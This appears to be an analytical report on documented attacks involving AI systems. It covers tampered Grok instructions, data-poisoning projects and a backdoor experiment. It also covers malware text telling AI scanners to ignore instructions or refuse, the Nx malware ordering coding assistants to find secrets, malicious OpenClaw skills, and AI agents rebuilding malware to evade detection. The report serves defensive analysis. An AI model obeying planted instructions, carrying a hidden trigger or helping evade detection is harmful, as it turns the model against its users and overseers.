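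xAI had blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February as well, according to The Decoder. After the one in May, it promised further checks and began to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub. Publication gives outsiders something to compare with Grok's behaviour, provided that the published text is the text in use. It doesn't prevent bad instructions. In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another directive, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Users could see in both months that something had gone wrong. They could not have worked out from the replies whether a rogue employee or the company was responsible.

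### Activists who poison AI on purpose

Opponents of AI began organised attempts to damage models in January 2026. Futurism describes Poison Fountain, a project whose organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They offer website owners links to hide in their pages that lead AI developers' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. This is sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's terms, because the aim is to make models perform worse.

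Futurism reports no measured effect on any model, and says it is unclear how many sites will take part or how easily developers will filter out the material. The project's task is harder than the laboratory finding about 250 documents might suggest, because its buggy code would be mixed with an enormous amount of working code, and public code already contains many accidental mistakes. Activists would probably need a far larger share of the training text to make a model noticeably worse at programming. Developers can also run code automatically and discard what fails, although this might miss subtle logic errors.

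A member of the project told The Register that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. If that is true, they may endanger those companies more through their jobs than through the project's links, because an employee could learn what the filters miss.

Other activists gather on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum that also dates from January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August. They do have a documented success. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a running joke on the forum. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one of the posts, which says that Trump caught the disease from a bite by Vice President JD Vance and that Vance died at age 205. Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action against the forum because "it is clearly satire".

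The story almost certainly reached DuckDuckGo's model through search, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it, which suggests training. DuckDuckGo's help pages explain that the feature, Search Assist, looks for relevant web pages, writes a short answer from them and links to one or two. AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page records that this answer cited a fabricated article from a source called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Trump's supposed death was on 7 June and the incident was reported on 25 June, too soon for the story to have come from training. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (2026) also notes that DuckDuckGo relies on models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

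DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it fixed the answer. This was a fairly harmless attack on model outputs, and it isn't evidence that the activists have altered a model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes their larger hope, that future models will learn from enough bad material to become unreliable. The joke in Search Assist's summary is very little evidence of how likely that is.

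### Why the known cases are crude

These cases became public in similar ways:

| Case | Did someone plant or change something? | Did a deployed model take it in? | Did outputs change? | Did it serve an attack? | Who did it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and Pliny's repository | Yes | Plausible | Unproven | No, a demonstration | Pliny | He announced it |
| R1's flawed code | Political training, probably | Yes, if so | Probably, modestly | No evidence | DeepSeek, if anyone | A firm tested obvious political subjects |
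| Grok in May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if unauthorised | Someone xAI hasn't named | It answered unrelated questions in public |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Intended as sabotage | An anonymous group | The group sought publicity |
| DuckDuckGo's rabies answer | Yes | Yes, through search | Yes | Yes, as a protest | Members of r/poisonai, apparently | The answer was absurd |

A clumsy alteration makes many answers obviously strange, which gives many people a good chance of noticing it. Someone who alters a model carefully will limit the change to a few situations and make the bad answer look like an ordinary mistake, so users who see it will probably blame the model. A tester who doesn't know which company or subject to ask about may never ask a question that triggers the bad answer. CrowdStrike admits to a version of this problem, saying that it studied political biases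 that were fairly easy to anticipate "and thus prove".

A laboratory experiment suggests how hard a backdoor can be to detect. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* ("Are larger AI models easier to poison?", 凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic trained an agent to produce a harmful command when a file path contained a particular company's name. The agent never did so in their tests of ordinary requests, and further training on clean data didn't remove the behaviour. The reported success rate of 92.7% is the share of tests in which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If the attempts were independent and every test equally vulnerable, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure, so someone who tried the right file path once could easily see nothing wrong.

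This skews the record a great deal. In an invented example, take 100 altered models, of which 20 have crude changes and 80 have careful ones. Suppose that people discover 90% of the crude changes and 5% of the careful ones:

- known crude cases: 90% of 20 = 18
- known careful cases: 5% of 80 = 4
- share of known cases that are crude: 18 / 22 ≈ 82%

Most of the alterations in this example are careful, but only 4 of the 22 known cases are, so anyone who saw only the known cases would conclude that attackers are clumsy. If there were no careful alterations, the public would know of 18 cases instead of 22 and would have trouble telling the two situations apart. The shortage of known subtle cases is therefore poor evidence that subtle attacks are rare and no evidence that they are common. There is a separate reason to expect fewer careful alterations, which is that they are harder to make and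 fewer people can make them.

Two other things probably distort the record. First, developers test models before release, so they may catch some crude poisoning that the public never hears about. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that models poisoned by today's simple methods are unlikely to reach production. A system prompt can change after those tests, as Grok's did, so crude changes to instructions have a better chance of reaching users. Second, models that anyone can download get more scrutiny. CrowdStrike could run R1's raw weights 30,250 times without asking DeepSeek, but outsiders can't do that with the weights of ChatGPT or Claude. The two DeepSeek cases therefore don't show that Chinese models are tampered with more than others.

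## Incidents involving the AI tools of developers and defenders

Nobody has tied any of these altered models to a hacking operation. Hackers have tried to manipulate AI during real operations, but by simpler means. They have put text where a defender's malware scanner would read it, or given orders to the AI assistant on a computer they had already broken into.

### UAC-0099's note to malware scanners

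In September 2026 the Slovak security firm ESET reported that a group known as UAC-0099 had put a request for help with making a nuclear weapon into a malicious script used in an attack on a target in Ukraine (*GuardBreaker*, 2026). The request was in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs a program, so it did not affect what the script did. ESET thinks the group wrote it for security tools built on language models. Such a tool might refuse to continue, because its developer had trained it to refuse requests of this kind, and never reach the malicious code further down.

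UAC-0099 emails its targets a link to an archive file and tricks them into running the script inside, which installs MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads further malware. An AI scanner could stop the attack before the victim opened the file, and ESET infers that the group thought the target might use one. That is plausible, because the group's malware has also checked victims' computers for programs that analysts use. But a comment is easy to add, so the group may have included it without knowing whether the target used AI. The group may also have aimed the comment at security firms, which study files uploaded to VirusTotal, a Google service that runs suspicious files past many scanners. In February 2026 somebody in Ukraine uploaded two samples related to MATCHBOIL there.

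The link between the script and UAC-0099 is fairly firm, because ESET says only this group uses MATCHBOIL. The link to Russia is weaker. ESET's *MATCHBOIL* (2026), published in October, states with medium confidence that the group is aligned with Russian interests, based on the group's choice of victims. UAC-0099 spies on Ukrainian government bodies, financial institutions and news media. ESET has also found MATCHBOIL at Ukrainian transport companies, a manufacturer and, in June 2026, an energy company. Someone who wanted to frame Russia could pick the same victims, but would have had to keep doing so since at least 2022.

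ESET adds that UAC-0099 can act as an "initial access broker" for Sandworm, the Russian military hackers who tripped Ukraine's circuit breakers in 2022, by breaking into networks and passing the access on. If so, the group is closer to the Russian state than its list of victims would suggest. But ESET's term "Russia-aligned" doesn't specify who employs the group's members. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* goes further and calls them "Russian state hackers".

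Nobody has shown that the comment worked. ESET does not name any scanner that the comment stopped, and its researchers found the script anyway. There is good evidence that someone planted the text to help an attack and reasonable evidence of who did it, but no evidence on whether a deployed model read the text or how it responded.

### Earlier messages to AI analysts

In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal what seems to have been the first malware with a message for AI tools that analyze malware. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program, which its author had named Skynet, contained a passage telling any AI that examined it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. When the researchers gave the program to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models continued their analysis without following the instructions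 in the passage.

Skynet wasn't much of a threat in other respects either. It collected private files but only printed them on the screen, and it set up resources that it never used. A consultant at Check Point told The Stack that the malware was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication". Its author remains unknown, and Check Point could only guess whether the aim was to test an idea or make a statement.

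Skynet's author wanted the AI to give a false answer, whereas UAC-0099 wanted it to refuse to answer. A refusal should be easier to get. Developers train models to ignore instructions in the documents they read, but they also train them to refuse requests about nuclear weapons, and UAC-0099 was trying to exploit this second safeguard, which usually works. However, a refusal is conspicuous. An analyst who asks an assistant about a script and gets a refusal about weapons will probably look at the script more closely. The trick mainly helps an attacker where software scans thousands of files without human review and treats a missing verdict as a pass.

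Another set of attackers had already tried something similar in June 2026. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports that, in a wave of attacks called Hades, the attackers put malicious code into 37 releases of 19 packages on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download components. Many of the packages were for bioinformatics. The file that held the malware began with text meant for AI scanners.

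Two security firms describe that text differently. StepSecurity, whose analysis Zscaler quotes, says the text contained instructions for the model to ignore the code below and call the package clean, an approach Skynet's author had also tried. Socket found fake system instructions and content about nuclear and biological weapons, which looked designed to confuse a scanner or make it refuse the task. The text may have been meant to do both, or it may have varied between samples. ESET mentions another tactic, used in a package on npm, the equivalent library for JavaScript. Someone had repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can take in before it reached the malicious part.

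Socket doesn't think such text is much use against a well-built scanner. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the firm as saying that it is "not a magical bypass". Older tools that look for known patterns, or that run the file in isolation and watch what it does, ignore comments. The text threatens only systems that send the start of a file to a language model and rely on the reply.

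There is very little evidence that the text ever fooled a scanner in use. Zscaler marks the false "clean" verdict as "observed" in a table of ways that AI scanners fail, but it observed only the instruction in the file, not a scanner following it. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes the only reported test, which it calls "by no means scientific". A user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Fable to examine the file and got a notice that the chat had been paused. This makes the mechanism believable, though a commercial scanner may have different filters from a consumer chatbot. Socket detected the Hades packages on the day of the wave, so the text didn't hide them from everyone.

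By the time ESET published its findings, the weapons trick had been public for nearly three months. UAC-0099 could simply have copied it.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

An attacker has more to gain from a developer's AI assistant than from a scanner, because the assistant can often read files and run commands. In July 2025 a hacker targeted the extension that connects Amazon's assistant, Q, to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon’s AI Assistant* says that the hacker added malicious code on 13 July and that Amazon released it to the public four days later. The code contained an instruction for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

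The hacker told the technology site 404 Media that getting the text into Amazon's official extension took only a proposed change to its public code (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives a more specific account in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The system that builds the extension held a GitHub access token, a kind of digital key, with wider permissions than it needed. The hacker used the token to add the code, and the next release included it automatically. Both accounts may well be true, since a proposed change can sometimes make a build system reveal its keys.

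Developers had installed the extension more than 950,000 times, according to HackMag. That figure covers all versions, so fewer people would have received the altered one, 1.84.0.

AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so no customer's systems changed. According to SC Media, the hacker said the wiper was defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's "security theater". Outsiders can't check this claim, and anyone whose sabotage had failed could say the same. However, the hacker went to a journalist, which fits a protest better than a theft.

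Because the code never ran, Q presumably never received the instruction, and nobody knows whether it would have obeyed. The case is therefore weak evidence that someone can make an assistant destroy its user's work. It is much stronger evidence that an attacker can deliver such an instruction to users, because unauthorised text got past one of the world's largest software companies and reached customers' computers in a genuine update.

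### The Nx packages, August 2025

A month later an attacker did use AI assistants against their users. JavaScript developers use a set of tools called Nx to organise and build large projects, and it is installed about 6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025 the attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours.

Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the project's own account of how this happened. Nx automatically checked the title of every change that outsiders proposed. The check ran with access to the project's secrets and passed the title along without making sure it was harmless. The attacker proposed a change whose title contained commands, and the system ran them. This allowed the attacker to obtain the token that Nx used to publish new versions. This step involved no language model, but it exploited a similar confusion between data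 and instructions.

When a developer installed one of the malicious versions, the malware first collected passwords and access tokens by ordinary means. It then looked for three command-line AI assistants: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it prompted the assistant to search the computer and list files that might contain secrets, then uploaded those files. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* describes this as probably one of the first documented cases of its kind.

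The malware was already running on the computer and gave the assistants the order as if the user had typed it. This wasn't indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant comes across the order in a document. It still meets the definition of an attack on model outputs, because the attacker wanted the victims' assistants to act against their owners.

According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a follow-up by the cloud security firm Wiz, more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to publish over 6,700 private code repositories from at least 480 accounts. Wiz told more than 50 large organisations that the attack had affected them, and most hadn't known.

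The AI assistants contributed little of this. Wiz could measure their part unusually well, because the malware posted what it stole in public repositories under the victims' own accounts:

- About half the victims had at least one of the three assistants installed, most often Claude.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default limits on which folders it could open blocked almost a quarter of its searches.
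- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.
- The assistants' searches led to stolen data in fewer than a quarter of cases.

Wiz found over 20,000 files that the malware had taken in this way, containing fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets, so the assistants probably accounted for under 5% of them. The two counts may not cover exactly the same victims, since Wiz had data on only a little over a thousand, but even allowing for that, the share would be below 10%.

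A simple program that searched for likely file names might have worked as well, without any risk of refusal. Wiz suggests that the attacker valued flexibility and the chance to evade security software, which may not flag a request to an AI assistant. The attacker tried at least three versions of the prompt within hours, and one that presented the search as authorised security work made refusals more common.

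Of the incidents in this section, the Nx attack has the best evidence on the first four of the five questions. Someone planted the instruction, deployed models received it, some carried it out, and the attacker used the results in a theft. The fifth remains open because neither Strumpflohner nor Wiz names a suspect. The attacker reached victims' accounts through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and stored the stolen data on GitHub instead of renting a server that investigators could trace.

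### OpenClaw skills, early 2026

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, usually with wide access to their files and accounts. Users extend it with "skills", which are packages for particular jobs such as posting messages or shopping, and share them on a public marketplace called ClawHub. Anyone who gets a user to install a skill can put text or code into an agent that can already open the user's files.

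In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal warned about malicious skills. Google Threat Intelligence Group says in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that it observed people distributing packages that posed as skills but contained hidden routines to run unauthorised commands. These packages could download more malware or find and steal private data. The group calls the method opportunistic. It does not give a number of victims or name a suspect.

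Google's description doesn't make clear whether these skills attacked the model's outputs, because the hidden routines could have worked in two ways. If a skill's text instructed OpenClaw to fetch and run a harmful program, the skill did attack the model's outputs, since the agent was doing what the attacker wanted. If the skill came with a program that ran by itself, OpenClaw was only a way to deliver malware, as a game or a browser extension might be.

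Shortly before these packages appeared, when OpenClaw was still called Moltbot, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly built a supply-chain attack through its marketplace to show that it was possible. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes it as one of three experiments. O'Reilly's work shows that a stranger could get a skill to users, but only the packages that Google observed are evidence that people with bad intentions did so.

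OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub with a tool called Code Insight, which approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. Because Code Insight relies on a language model, people who publish malicious skills now have a reason to include the kind of text that UAC-0099 put in its script.

### LiteLLM and what the thieves left alone

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, software that many companies use to connect their applications to language models. The group wanted credentials and is not known to have changed any model's outputs.

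The attack began with Trivy, a tool that developers use to check their software for security flaws. TeamPCP replaced a stored copy of Trivy with a malicious one, and projects that automatically downloaded the latest version, including LiteLLM, ran it. According to Zscaler, this led to a version of LiteLLM with an extra file that ran whenever the computer started any Python program, even one unrelated to AI.

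TeamPCP used programs like this to steal cloud keys and GitHub tokens, then made money from them through ransomware and extortion groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, dealt with numerous cases linked to the wider campaign, but gives no count of LiteLLM's victims. The attribution is good because TeamPCP claimed responsibility and Zscaler has high confidence that it was behind the early waves. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that Australian authorities arrested two alleged members in August 2026.

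The attribution doesn't extend to the Hades packages. On 12 May TeamPCP published the source code of its malware and offered a $1,000 prize for the largest supply-chain attack built from it. Finding that code in a later attack therefore doesn't show that TeamPCP carried it out. TeamPCP or someone hoping to win the prize could have written the weapons text in Hades.

LiteLLM still matters here because it is a gateway through which an application's questions to the model and the model's answers both pass. If the haulage company's assistant used a compromised gateway, the attacker could add a sentence to the company's standing instructions, replace the bank's phone number in an answer, or send the clerk's question to another model.

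A thief might use a stolen GitHub token to edit instructions that a company keeps with its code, or a stolen cloud key to get access to the documents that its AI assistant searches. Google Threat Intelligence Group is also concerned that intruders could use a company's own AI systems to find and collect its confidential information, much as attackers tried to do on individual computers with the Nx malware.

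TeamPCP had a good reason not to change the answers, because stolen keys are worth money immediately, while a false phone number in an answer makes money only if a clerk calls it. It is less certain that no buyer of those keys has changed anything. After a credential theft, companies usually replace the credentials and look for malware, but they may never compare their assistant's instructions with an older copy.

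### Attempts and flaws since then

In June 2026 attackers targeted the configuration files of AI programming tools. On 5 June someone used a stolen account to add four files to a Microsoft project, each aimed at a different tool. Pillar Security's *Your Agents Answer to Hades* says that the same malware reached 73 Microsoft repositories, which GitHub disabled.

Only one of the four files, the one for the code editor Cursor, was strictly an attack on model outputs. Zscaler describes it as an instruction that Cursor's AI agent would receive every time it started. The files for Claude Code, Gemini Code Assist and Visual Studio Code made the software run the attacker's program as soon as a developer opened the project or started a session there, without a model having to read anything or make a decision. Zscaler gives no example of Cursor's agent following the instruction, so the damage to Microsoft's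 repositories isn't evidence that it did.

A July 2026 bug report for Gemini CLI contained a hidden request for an AI agent to copy an access token. The same caution applies here, because the attempt, though skilful, doesn't establish that the agent leaked a token. Confirming a breach would also require a log of the agent acting on the request and a sign that the attacker received the token. In the Nx case, the uploaded files provided most of this kind of evidence.

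Companies also publish warnings about flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. AWS (2025) fixed weaknesses in Amazon Q and in Kiro, another of its programming tools, partly by making the tools ask the user before running certain commands. In Kiro, instructions hidden in other material could cause an attacker's code to run. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later flaw, in which opening a malicious project could run commands if the user chose to trust it. These bulletins are good evidence that the tools were vulnerable, but they shouldn't be counted as attacks.

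### Why break-ins come first

The evidence is stronger for the criminal cases than for the state one. In the Nx attack, victims' own AI assistants helped carry out a real theft. The attacker is unknown, and their behaviour suggests but doesn't prove that they were a criminal. TeamPCP certainly was. But in both cases the money or data came mostly from stolen credentials, which the attackers got through weaknesses in how developers publish software. Manipulating the AI yielded little in the Nx attack, and TeamPCP apparently didn't need to do it.

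The Nx figures date from August 2025, and the same method might be more or less effective today. Coding assistants are now far more capable, so one that agreed to help would probably search more thoroughly than the assistants that stopped at Nx's own folder. But AI developers have had more than a year to train their models to refuse such orders, and a current assistant may also be better at recognising a theft. Somebody would have to test the method on current tools to find out which change matters more.

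The evidence about states consists of one comment in one script, by a group that ESET links to Russia with medium confidence. It shows that hackers who serve a government's interests have started to think about defenders' AI. They used the comment to protect ordinary malware, and writing it took no special skill. The technique is much less sophisticated than poisoning a coding model, as happens in Banerjee and Aarne's story, and it is little indication of whether any intelligence service is working on something like that.

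A state that used this method better would also be harder to catch. The Nx malware posted its results publicly, and the Amazon Q hacker called a journalist. A spy who secretly asked an official's AI assistant to list interesting files would leave most of the evidence on the official's computer, in a log of requests that looked like the official's own.

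## What AI developers and governments report about attackers

The companies that run AI models also keep logs, and in 2026 they published a lot about the hackers, spies and propagandists they found among their own users. Nearly all of it is about attackers using AI as a tool. Attackers may prefer to use AI that way, but companies searching their own accounts would mostly find this kind of use even if attacks on model outputs were common.

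### A Russian spying operation run through Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was the work of a group it calls GTG-20006, which spied on Ukrainian and other European governments, on people connected to US foreign policy, and on makers of military drones. The group gave much of its routine work to AI agents:

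1. Some agents researched and registered web domains, then set up the servers for phishing emails.
2. Others sent the emails and watched for victims whose computers the group now controlled.
3. Monitoring agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware.
4. If they had, agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it.

People chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.

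Step 4 matters most to defenders. Security firms usually respond to new malware by adding a signature, a pattern that identifies the malware, to their products. The attackers then have to produce a new version. Anthropic thinks a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", change the malware faster than defenders can add signatures. It gives no figure for how often the rebuilt versions escaped detection.

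The group targeted more than 20 organisations, though Anthropic may know of some only from the group's plans or scans. The group stole email from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Anthropic cautiously links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the American and British governments say are part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. It says its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, and that one operator, a Russian speaker who used the name JackPoterz, had methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. It doesn't state a level of confidence or say who employed the operator. Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, taking over hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. That report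 supports Anthropic's description of the group's activities more than its attribution.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an earlier campaign, GTG-1002, in which suspected state-sponsored hackers also had AI carry out attacks largely by itself. Anthropic says that by September 2026 every class of attacker it investigated had begun working this way. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access to Claude, targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Automation on this scale is therefore now weak evidence that a government is involved, which makes the fifth of the five questions harder to answer.

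The attackers used Claude as a tool in all these operations. But GTG-20006 also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. An army with a copy of the enemy's vision software could test camouflage against it in a laboratory rather than in combat. That use is an inference, and the stolen material would be at least as useful to someone who wanted to copy the drone or disrupt its production, because it included a parts list, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

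### Google's automated attack

Google's reports show how quickly AI developed as a tool for attackers during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that AI was making attackers more productive. By September, according to CyberInsider, the group had found a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the September edition still reported no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Google reported such attacks in the November edition.

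The system, which Google named exploit_agent, took advantage of security updates. When a software maker fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. exploit_agent did this continuously for popular web applications, using several language models. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted a program to exploit it and ran the program automatically, presumably against sites that hadn't installed the update. Investigators found exploit_agent and data stolen from victims on a server that its operator had left exposed. The operator seems to have been interested mostly in French media, entertainment and education websites.

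Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an operation with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". But he quotes Google as saying only that attackers fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and removing rival hackers' tools, which a person may have run. Somebody had to set up the system and give it access to the models.

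Whether it was the first such attack depends on the definition. In September, Anthropic had already described criminals whose agents looked for flaws in live websites and exploited them without supervision. Google may be using a stricter definition, or it may mean only the first it has seen.

The evidence that the hackers spoke Russian comes from comments in the code, including one explaining where to enter the keys for the AI models. Google names no group or state, which seems right because a criminal anywhere could have copied a tool that a Russian speaker wrote.

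### Switzerland's first cases

Governments hear about attacks from victims, so they don't depend on an AI company noticing a suspicious account. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, an advisory published by Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, announced the country's first confirmed attacks by AI agents and reported that every attack known to the agency had succeeded. Two days later, the agency's director said in a broadcast interview that four of five attacks had succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The agency may have learned of a failed attack after publishing the advisory, but nobody has explained the change.

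It isn't known who was behind the attacks. The advisory doesn't explain how the agency established that AI agents carried them out, which is hard to do. According to The Hacker News's summary, an Italian government bulletin warns that each action by such an agent looks like normal traffic. Investigators have to look at the timing, volume and order of the actions, and a skilled person with good scripts might leave a similar pattern.

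The Italian bulletin describes agents that broke into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These warnings concern old weaknesses, such as missing passwords and outdated software, which attackers can now find and exploit faster. None of the three agencies is reported to have described an attack that manipulated the victim's own AI.

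### What the reports say about AI as a target

Google's May 2026 report covers AI as an attackers' tool and AI as a target in separate parts, and the first is several times longer. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that frontier models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise" and that attackers were targeting the software around them, such as OpenClaw's skills and LiteLLM. The report lists 12 techniques from MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI. Only one, TeamPCP's compromise of AI software, was aimed at AI systems that other people rely on. The other 11 are mostly ways of getting access to models or using them for hacking.

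Google's judgement about frontier models is believable, but Google gives no test results or counts to support it and doesn't define "direct compromise". It probably means that Google had not seen anyone tamper with a leading model's weights or training. It can't mean that models always resist manipulation, because the same report describes attackers who got past safeguards by telling a model to act as a security expert. Google makes one of the leading models, so it is unusually well placed to know about direct compromises but also has an interest in reporting none.

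Later evidence doesn't clearly overturn the judgement. Eclypsium altered a model's weights in memory in October, but this was a demonstration done with Nvidia's help. Neither Riley nor Otto mentions a corrupted frontier model among Google's November findings. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which covers Google's September report, says that criminals' prices for stolen AI accounts and credentials had more than doubled in 2026. AI is a target here, but the thieves want to run their own work at someone else's expense and have no reason to change what the model tells its owner.

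Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, broke into hotel-booking and financial companies before turning to the AI industry. The group put malicious instructions into a closed environment that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. This gave it the credentials held there, including the vendor's keys for several companies' models. It tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group was trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but failed.

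The evidence for this case is good on most of the five questions. Somebody planted instructions, a deployed system took them in and did what the attacker wanted, and the result was a theft by a group that Anthropic can at least describe. It is less clear that a model was responsible, because Anthropic doesn't say which model followed the instructions, and ordinary software in the vendor's environment might have followed them instead. Anthropic's report is clearer about some other attackers, who used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM.

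Anthropic also found that a criminal group, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' questions to a different model and stole their account credentials. Anyone in that position could also edit the answers, as could someone who controlled a compromised gateway, but Anthropic doesn't report that this group did.

### What 289 incidents can measure

The largest public count of AI-assisted attacks is a website that the security writer Daniel Miessler built in late 2026. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026, each with one of three grades:

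- **Confirmed** (146): the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts.
- **Strong** (110): a credible firm or agency infers that the attacker used AI, for example from the style of the code.
- **Suspected** (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

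The grades measure how good the evidence is that an attacker used AI, not how much harm the attack did. A confirmed case may still depend on one company's account. The site found only one independent publisher for 201 of the 289 cases.

The list has 27 attacks from 2024 and 177 from the first ten and a half months of 2026. AI ran none of the 2024 attacks even semi-autonomously, and 79 of the 2026 attacks at least semi-autonomously. Some of that growth is surely real, since attackers have used 14 of the 154 free hacking tools in Miessler's companion index, all of which are built around AI agents. But AI companies also published more over the same period, and the site warns that its counts cover only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) says the two sites have certainly missed some cases and got others wrong.

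The definition of an attack is also broad. The earliest entry is a fake kidnapping in which the criminals apparently cloned someone's voice, which most people would call fraud rather than hacking.

The list can't show how common attacks on model outputs are, because it includes an attack only if the attacker used AI. UAC-0099 could have written its comment about nuclear weapons without AI, and an attacker could forge an airline support page without it too. A few output attacks may still be on the list. The label on one entry from March 2025 refers to fraudulent prompts and an agent called aixbt, which suggests that the agent was the victim. But the site doesn't count such cases separately, so the 289 attacks that used AI are not evidence that attacks on AI are rare.

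Anthropic's statistics have a similar limit because they rely on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Anthropic mapped all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity to the catalogue, but criticizes it for having no category for an agent that runs a whole attack by itself. The catalogue also has no obvious place for a false phone number in a chatbot's answer.

### What a provider can see

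A model provider can see the accounts on its own service and, within any limits agreed with customers, what those accounts send to the model. This is sometimes a better view than anyone else has. Anthropic points out that a social network usually discovers an influence operation after its posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see the operators planning it. But Anthropic also says that it loses sight of these operations once they go live and then relies on public reporting and other companies' data.

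Attackers can also hide among legitimate customers by using stolen keys, because the activity appears under the key owner's name. The French-speaking activist rotated between stolen keys for this reason. exploit_agent used some models on locally controlled machines, so no outside provider would have seen those prompts.

AI developers mostly have to guess how attackers use other companies' services. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. It didn't think they had used Gemini, so it had no prompts to examine. It inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had a tidy, textbook-like layout, explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Text planted on a web page would rarely contain such clues, and even if it did, they wouldn't show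 why the text was planted.

OpenAI's reports on malicious uses of its models also concern accounts on its own service. How much a provider's silence about output attacks counts therefore depends on the kind of attack:

| Attack on model outputs | What a model provider could see | How much its silence counts |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the provider's model to write or test planted instructions | The account and its prompts | A fair amount |
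| The provider's model reads planted instructions in a customer's application | The text, buried in ordinary traffic | Some |
| An attacker publishes poisoned pages for future training | The pages, if it knows what to look for in its training data | Little |
| An attacker corrupts another company's model | Almost nothing | Almost none |
| An intelligence service attacks a classified system | Usually nothing | None |

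The provider would be best placed to know about tampering with its own weights or training data, but it might not want to publish what it found. It could lose customers, or the authorities could ask it to stay quiet during an investigation. Anthropic says that GTG-50020 never got into its systems, but that doesn't establish whether anyone else has.

Google's silence should count for slightly more than the silence of a company that has only a chatbot to monitor, because Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, examines victims' networks after break-ins. Mandiant's staff could find an altered system prompt or a tampered document store there, but only if they checked for one.

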